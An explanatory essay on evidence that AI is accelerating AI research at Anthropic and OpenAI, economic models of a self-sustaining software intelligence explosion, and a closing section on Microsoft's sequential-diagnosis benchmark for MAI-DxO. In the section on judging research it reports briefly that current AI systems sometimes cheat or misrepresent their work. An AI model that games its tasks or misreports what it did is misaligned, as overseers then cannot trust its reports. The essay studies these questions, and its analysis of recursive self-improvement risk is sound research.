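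Anthropic puts the doubling time at about four months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 revision of the measure, gives about tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. METR's older estimate was seven months. The test now has too few long tasks to measure the latest models precisely, so METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, worked for "at least" 16 hours.

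A 50% success rate is a low standard for unsupervised work. A model that succeeds on half of all 12-hour tasks will complete five in a row about 3% of the time, if its failures are independent. Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same at 80% reliability, though the tasks a model can do that reliably are shorter.

### What the companies report about themselves

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer there now merges eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

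OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports AI's working time rather than its share of code. By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, whereas before June their total was below the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. None of this translates directly into research progress, because an agent can spend eight hours on something a person would do in one, or would not do at all.

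Anthropic has tried to measure research more directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the work of AI research and development is done by AI itself. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (AI working entirely alone). At level 4 the AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's part in it.

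By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It did none of the measured work entirely alone. The speed of the change is more informative than the level, because a grader that is too generous to Claude would probably have been too generous in February as well. Still, the company used its own model to grade that model's contribution, which is a reason to treat the estimates with caution.

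Having Claude lead a quarter of the work would not by itself make research much faster. Suppose the 26% of tasks it leads had taken up 26% of researchers' time. If those tasks now took none, and everything else took as long as before, the bottleneck rule would give a speedup of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Any doubling would have to come mostly from the much larger share of the work that people and Claude do together.

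### Trials of developer productivity

Randomised trials can measure how AI affects developers' speed, whereas lines of code and agent hours measure only activity. In the best-known trial, run in early 2025, METR randomly selected the tasks on which a group of open-source developers could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower, according to a note on researcher productivity by Kwa (2026), a METR staff member. Part of the reason was that they had little experience with the tools.

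The trial dates from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model with the hour-and-a-half limit, so it is weak evidence of what AI does for developers now. METR could not run a good trial with newer models because developers had become too unwilling to work without AI. Engineers and researchers it surveyed instead reported getting about twice as much done. Developers' reluctance to give AI up is some evidence that it helps them, but the 2025 trial is the best reason to distrust people's estimates of how much.

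Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the wording of the question and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

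Kwa tried to avoid relying on opinions by starting from the eightfold increase in code. The calculation treats research as combining code with other work, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. In its simplest version, if code output grows by a factor of M and researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, research output per person grows by a factor of M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, that factor is about 2.83.

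The bottleneck rule gives an overall speedup of only 1.78 times when half the work becomes eight times faster, because it assumes that a project needs fixed amounts of each kind of work. If that were true of AI research, even infinitely fast coding could only double what a researcher finishes, and therefore the amount of code. But Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so its researchers must be using code in place of other work or writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before.

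Code of the second kind may be worth very little. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming all the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. AI-written code may also be wordier. In the 2025 trial, developers with AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines as those without it. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as it used to be, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4, and a more detailed version of the model then gives a gain of 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's best guess for the gain from coding agents alone is about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with this estimate, and it describes the spring of 2026, when Claude led much less of the research than it did by August.

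### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models during the work.

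METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale for combining many benchmark scores into one number per model. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

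The result depends a good deal on the method. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says the lower number could be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. METR also warns that the models are close to the maximum score on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, and that faster gains on well-specified tasks may not mean equally fast gains on messier work.

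The speedup was hard to see from outside the labs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. The unreleased models make that view much harder to defend. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times, well above the 1.15 to 1.3 times that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted for the year.

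METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup. If progress is now twice as fast as before and the contributions simply add up, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Advances in training can produce a speedup without AI doing any research. Epoch AI found evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and the apparent cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR's comparison period already includes the first reasoning models, so their arrival cannot explain a further speedup after October 2025, though another advance of that size could.

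The public cannot see the reasons for the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could name the kinds of evidence that are missing, which include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders will find this claim, one of the most important in the assessment, especially hard to check.

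Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain. But without it, readers have only a benchmark trend that fits either a small speedup or a very large one, and METR's word that the other evidence points to a speedup of about two times. METR has some reason to be careful with Anthropic, since it acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions. One team member had also discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable.

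The exact size of the speedup matters because Anthropic has a safety threshold at a doubling. The threshold is met if progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In a public document in August, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in a confidential version was just below two, and it added that it might plausibly have passed two already. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the confidential version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning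 threshold.

Anthropic has conflicting incentives about how fast it appears. It is about to sell shares, so it gains from looking fast. But Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that in September, while METR's staff were still working at the company, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

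If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace may require about ten times as much research labour. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

Better models come from more training compute and better software. Cotra multiplies the two to get "effective compute", so their growth rates add up. Suppose compute used to supply a third of the growth and software two thirds. If total growth doubles while compute grows as before, software has to supply 2 − 1/3 = 5/3 of the old total, which is 2.5 times its old contribution. If compute used to supply half, software has to supply 3 times its old contribution. Cotra gives the same range, 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of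 the speedup and AI's share in it are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute, which gives the two equal weight. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, making software progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

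This step depends heavily on weighting labour and compute equally. Greenblatt has suggested 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, which would reduce the range to between 3.5 and 7.4. If labour's weight were only a third, the range would be 8 to 27. Nobody outside the companies has good data on the true weights, and Anthropic has redacted some of the evidence that would help.

The last step in Cotra's argument is that ideas get harder to find. At twice the pace, researchers use up the easy ideas twice as fast, while the number of people grows at about the old rate. AI therefore has to help more and more to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra does not give an exact calculation, but an invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that research effort used to have to double every year to keep progress steady. Six months at twice the speed uses up a year's worth of ideas, so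 effort must double, but normal growth in staff and chips has raised it only 1.41 times. Effort must therefore rise by another 1.41 times, which takes twice the labour because labour counts only as a square root. A fivefold increase in labour at the start would then have to become tenfold within half a year.

Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Giving every researcher nine assistants would usually achieve less, since ten people rarely get ten times as much valuable work done.

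The argument's starting figure is its weakest point. The table below applies Cotra's first two steps to the lower and upper ends of METR's plausible range, the estimate that includes all developers, and the central estimate. In each result, the lower number assumes that training compute previously accounted for a third of progress, and the higher number assumes half. The calculations assume that the whole speedup comes from AI and leave out the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

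| Speedup in overall progress | Speedup in software progress | Increase in research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

An overall speedup of 1.4 would thus need roughly the increase in labour that Kwa estimated for the spring, while a speedup of 2 would need far more. Cotra supports the larger number with informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models now speed them up about twelvefold. Developers misjudged their own speedup in similar self-reports in 2025, but an error of that size would be far too small to turn a threefold gain into a twelvefold one. A tenfold gain is possible, but a twofold or threefold gain also fits the public evidence.

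### Judging research

AI does best in research when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup. By April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic also had agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using $18,000 of compute and 800 hours of combined running time. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

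Models are much less reliable at deciding what is worth doing. Anthropic deliberately selected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A judge model, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for Anthropic's best model of November 2025. Anthropic reports in a footnote, rather than in the main text with that result, that on 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

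This kind of judgement may improve more slowly than coding has, because researchers can't quickly check whether a research direction is good. That makes the kind of training that worked for mathematics harder to apply.

Agents still often need human help with long tasks. At OpenAI, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days, and that current systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's work in November, and that none met the standard it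 expects of an employee.

Anthropic replies that AI research rarely needs a flash of genius. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. METR's assessment partly supports this, since it found a speedup even though AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

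But poor judgement matters more as everything else gets faster. By the bottleneck rule, researchers can work ten times faster only if the steps that AI cannot speed up originally took no more than a tenth of their time. Those steps include choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and stepping in when an agent goes wrong. Anthropic estimates that setting directions takes up a single-digit percentage of the work, which would leave room for a tenfold gain. It also says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

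## Whether AI could keep speeding itself up through software alone

Suppose AI took over the remaining human steps in AI research, including choosing problems and judging results. A company could then run as many AI researchers as its chips allowed, and each software improvement would let it run more or better ones on the same chips. In 2025, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examined whether progress would then keep accelerating or slow as the easy improvements ran out. A software-only explosion is the first kind to worry about because new software can be used almost immediately, while feedback loops that depend on producing new chips or building factories take years.

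### A model of the loop

Most analyses adapt a model that economists use for innovation in general. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured for instance by how much work a given chip can do with it, and let L be the amount of research labour. Leaving out a constant, the growth rate of A is

g = L^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

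Under full automation, L is the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. If better software halves the computing each one needs, the same chips can run twice as many, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling of A multiplies that rate by 2^(λ−β).

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling makes progress about 15% faster. After ten doublings, when the software is about a thousand times better, progress is four times as fast as it was at the start. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, progress is a quarter as fast after the same ten doublings. The difference λ − β is b in the earlier equation dA/dt = 0.1A^(1+b), where growth is hyperbolic if b is positive and slows down if b is negative.

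The returns to research effort, r = λ/β, give another way to state the same condition. Doubling the labour multiplies the pace by 2^λ, and the growing difficulty of new ideas cancels that gain once A has doubled λ/β times. One doubling of effort therefore produces r doublings of software, which under full automation means r doublings of labour. If r is above 1, each doubling of labour leads to more than one further doubling. The ratio is 1.5 in the accelerating example and 0.67 in the other.

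The automated workforce could, from the start, be far larger than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues, who include Jack Clark of Anthropic and the two researchers who wrote the Forethought study, estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. A model produces about half a million tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if an expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems.

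Twenty million researchers working at once would get in each other's way. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that many agents working in parallel can dramatically raise AI's abilities. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that more agents bring more "loss and repetition", and expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. In the model's terms, both argue that λ is low.

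### Estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three branches of AI research, measuring labour by the number of people publishing in each. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents two of these alongside estimates by Davidson and Houlden and by Erdil and colleagues.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
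|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Language models are the most relevant field, and the only one in the table whose range is entirely above 1. Forethought's own range is 1 to 4.

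Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how much software progress would speed up after full automation. Averaged over the three branches, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of A makes progress 1.31 times faster and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They start from the recent rate, at which software improvements double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. After about eight and a half doublings, progress would be ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks. Nine doublings would take about 17 months. These calculations assume that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

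The 17 months depend on the gap between λ and β as well as on r, because r determines whether progress accelerates and the gap determines how quickly. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, but growth economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. Halving both λ and β leaves r at about 1.39, but a tenfold pace then takes 17 doublings and about 32 months. In the other direction, the calculation leaves out any immediate jump in pace when millions of AI researchers start work.

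One likely reason for such a high λ is that companies were also adding chips during the years the data cover. Some of the gains attributed to researchers may have been possible only with larger computers, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge would bias r upward. The effect could be large. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without individual innovations and could account for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, while changes that work equally well at any scale contributed only about 2.6. If the stock of chips stopped growing, AI researchers might find fewer of the scale-dependent improvements that contributed most.

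Other omissions bias estimates of r downward. Most estimates ignore improvements made after an AI model's main training run, such as teaching it to use tools. The model used to estimate r also treats a better AI researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, though one brilliant researcher may find things that no number of mediocre ones would.

### Chips for experiments

Researchers have to test ideas, and in AI the tests use chips. If the chips are already busy, a million extra researchers may only lengthen the queue. How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace compute, for example by designing experiments more carefully so that fewer are necessary. Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity formula. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

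F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here F is effective research effort, K is compute for experiments, and both K and L start at 1. The number ρ (rho) sets how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution σ (sigma) equals 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means an elasticity below 1.

If K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, a negative ρ makes L^ρ shrink towards zero, so F approaches (½)^(1/ρ). That limit is 2⁵, or 32, when ρ = −0.2, and 2 when ρ = −1. The table shows how effective effort grows as L increases, including in the borderline case ρ = 0, where the formula becomes √(KL).

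| Increase in labour | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 | 24 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 2 |

The last column applies the bottleneck rule with half the work sped up. The ρ = 0 column uses the assumption behind Cotra's estimate that doubling overall progress takes about ten times the labour. For a tenfold increase in labour, ρ = 0 and ρ = −0.2 give almost the same answer, so data from the first stages of automation would hardly help to distinguish them. But for a millionfold increase, the answers differ by a factor of more than 40.

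Fixed compute can keep the loop from accelerating even when it sets no ceiling on effort. In the earlier accelerating example (λ = 0.6, β = 0.4), if ρ is 0, labour and compute have equal weights, and the compute for experiments stays fixed, each doubling of labour multiplies effective effort by only 1.41. After ten doublings of A, progress is half as fast as at the start, instead of four times as fast. If the historical estimates describe labour and compute growing together, r has to exceed 2 rather than 1 for progress to accelerate with these weights. None of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates is that high. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, the threshold falls to 1.82, and Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models is just above it.

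If ρ is below zero, the condition is far harder to meet. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that effective effort then has a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

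Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to researchers. If a company uses twice as much compute per employee when the relative price halves, σ is 1. If it uses more than twice as much, σ is above 1, and compute and labour are good substitutes. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that the companies used about six times as much compute per employee for each halving. On this estimate, limited compute would not prevent an explosion.

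But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current models, and those have become much more expensive. Whitfill and Wu therefore reran the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford instead of its raw compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

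Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute in both versions, but the two answers differ because the price moved in opposite directions relative to wages. In one version, the price of a unit of compute fell relative to wages, so companies appear to have chosen more of the cheaper input. In the other, the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, so companies appear to have paid more because they had no alternative. More efficient software doesn't remove that constraint, because it improves the experiments and the frontier models in the same proportion.

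Neither estimate is very reliable. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and many of the wages are guesses from job advertisements and salary websites. For the second estimate, Whitfill and Wu also needed to know how companies divide their compute, but they had only one report, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year, so the number of near-frontier experiments in their data never changes and cannot respond to prices. They warn that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong".

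The compute objection therefore remains unresolved, and it is the most serious one that Chan and colleagues discuss. They think much depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If a company can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, it can do a thousand times as many runs with the same compute. A fixed saving like this does not change the condition for an explosion, but AI that kept getting better at such predictions would keep easing the limit that compute places on progress.

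### Capability and efficiency

The basic model describes software by a single number, so in it enough weak AI researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research a given stock of chips yields on those tasks.

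An explosion requires AI both to become cheaper to run and to learn more tasks, each fast enough. If AI only became cheaper to run, the tasks that still need people would hold back the rest, as in the bottleneck rule. If it only learned more tasks, the company would have to spread the same chips over more work. Tadepalli calculates a rate of return for each kind of improvement, similar to r, and both rates have to be above 1.

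The return for efficiency is 1.07. Better software cuts the resources needed for a given level of AI performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Research staff at the leading companies have grown about 2.4 times a year, so efficiency has doubled slightly more often than research effort.

The return for capability is 3.45, which Tadepalli derives from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can finish. That length doubled every 131 days from 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software and the rest to more compute. He then uses the spread of lengths among 96 of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. This step is the shakiest, because METR compiled those tasks to test models and they may not resemble the work of an AI company. The calculation also assumes that only length makes a task hard, but models have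 more trouble choosing a research direction than writing a long program.

To allow for the uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them, and only the return on capability did in another 37%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The model omits chips for experiments, so the figure doesn't account for the objection that Whitfill and Wu studied. The model also omits AI with better research judgement than any human, which would make an explosion more likely.

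The rate of efficiency gains is the most useful input to measure, because uncertainty about it accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth produced one. Published estimates of the rate range from about 9% a year to more than threefold.

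### The time each round takes

The equations treat improvement as continuous, but a company has to finish a better system before that system can help build the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time this cycle takes the "generation time". If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any period, so software quality cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however much each generation improves on the last.

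Growth could still be faster than exponential. In Ord's example, dA/dt = A·log A, the growth rate equals the logarithm of A, so it doubles when A rises from a thousand to a million. With Chan and colleagues' exponent of 0.39, it would rise about fifteenfold. Growth accelerates in both cases, but A reaches infinity in a finite time only in the second. Since no real quantity becomes infinite, what matters in practice is how far growth accelerates before the generation time stops shrinking.

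Training runs may limit how fast software can improve, since they can take three months or more. At ten times today's pace, software would double about every two weeks, so it would have to double six or seven times during a single three-month run. Companies can partly get around this limit by improving a model after its main training or by making training more efficient. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would hold back progress.

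Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, models now learn largely by attempting problems and having their answers checked. AI research also allows fairly quick tests, but in fields such as biology the data may have to come from slower and more expensive real-world work. A software explosion might therefore make AI far better at building AI long before it improves AI in every field.

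### Naam's estimate and the replies

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, gave the best-known sceptical estimate in an essay of 27 September 2026. He argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". A weaker loop still speeds up research, but it cannot keep progress accelerating unless companies keep adding chips and people. Even without an explosion, Naam expects AI to advance faster than nearly any other technology.

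The model behind this figure comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper by nine economists, including Whitfill and Wu. Two of the nine wrote in a note published by METR (2026) that their suggested values for the model are "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They said the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, and Naam's conclusion depends most on that link. They looked at several possible bottlenecks, did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The range of five to ten is therefore much narrower than the evidence justifies.

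According to Smith, who published the essay, Naam supports this view by arguing that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability brings a smaller speedup than the last, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute. Naam also argues that AI progress showed no sign yet of accelerating.

Within six weeks, Naam could no longer rely on the last of these, the absence of acceleration, at least at Anthropic. METR found in November that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. But this does not show that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic was adding chips and staff throughout. In a software-only explosion, progress would have to accelerate without those additions, and no leading company has tested that by halting its chip purchases.

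The METR report doesn't refute the argument from diminishing returns. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also describes, accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the one before. This finding alone doesn't settle whether AI could keep speeding itself up, because the model already includes diminishing returns, in β, and an r of 1.5 is compatible with ideas getting steadily harder to find. Sceptics need to show that returns diminish quickly enough to outweigh the growth in AI labour, and the estimates of r are too uncertain to show that.

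The situation Naam describes, in which AI automates only short pieces of research, is changing quickly. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research and development led by Claude rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues agree with Naam that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. They and Naam disagree mostly about how fast the loop is strengthening, and a single estimate of its strength in September is weak evidence of that.

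A different objection is that AI cannot improve itself without a good measure of improvement. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argues that turning vague goals into targets that a model can't cheat on is most of the work. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Advances in AI also tend to spread beyond the task that prompted them. For example, researchers invented the Transformer for translation, but it also works for images. If AI became very good at AI research alone, Patel expects it could make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

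In a study with a Princeton student, Patel compared the training data and model designs of 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in models' initial training than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better computer-generated text, which AI researchers can produce without experts from other fields. That supports his view that AI could automate AI research. The study used between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 worth of computing, which is very little for a leading company. If results from experiments that cheap hold for the largest models, the shortage of chips matters much less than Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies.

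## Diagnosis on simulated patients

Diagnosis requires someone to examine the patient and run tests, but a language model can try to work out what the findings mean. Microsoft published a study of this reasoning in the journal *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced that, on simulated patients, its system MAI-DxO ("Diagnostic Orchestrator") correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases, compared with 36% for general physicians. On more typical emergency cases, also simulated, the scores were 80% and 47%.

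### From published case to exercise

Language models have done well on medical exams for years. But *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* points out that exams and published case challenges usually give all the information at the start and offer a list of answers. Doctors have to gather the information themselves. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

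King's team therefore built a test in which the player, a doctor or an AI, has to ask for each piece of information. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Science* paper, describes the test. The team used 304 consecutive case reports published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. The journal chose them mostly because they were puzzling and instructive. The player starts with only two or three sentences from a report. One case begins with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever, failing lungs and an unusually high proportion of red cells in his blood. The player can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

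A language model called the Gatekeeper answers players' questions from the full report. It gives a finding only when asked for it specifically, so a player has to order a complete blood count, for example, rather than "blood work". Players often ordered tests that the real doctors had not run. At first the Gatekeeper replied that those results were not available, but players could infer from this that they were on the wrong track. It now invents a realistic result that fits the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as potential problems and agreed that none had given away the diagnosis.

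Each round of questions counts as a visit to the doctor and adds $300 to the bill. Test prices come from a large American health system's 2023 price list. The bill shows which players order everything, but it doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

Another language model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, using a scale that physicians wrote. A 5 means the answer matches the published diagnosis or is more specific. A 4 means it names the right disease but misses a detail that would hardly change the treatment. Anything lower counts as wrong, including an answer in the right general category with the wrong cause. When physicians graded 112 of the answers, they disagreed with the model on five, and in four of those they thought the model's grade was too strict.

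### Five roles for one model

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that can run on any company's general-purpose language model. The model plays five doctors in turn:

- one keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases and updates it after every finding;
- one chooses up to three tests that would best tell those diseases apart;
- one argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that would refute it;
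- one suggests cheaper tests and can veto expensive ones that would reveal little;
- one checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or, if it is confident enough, gives its diagnosis.

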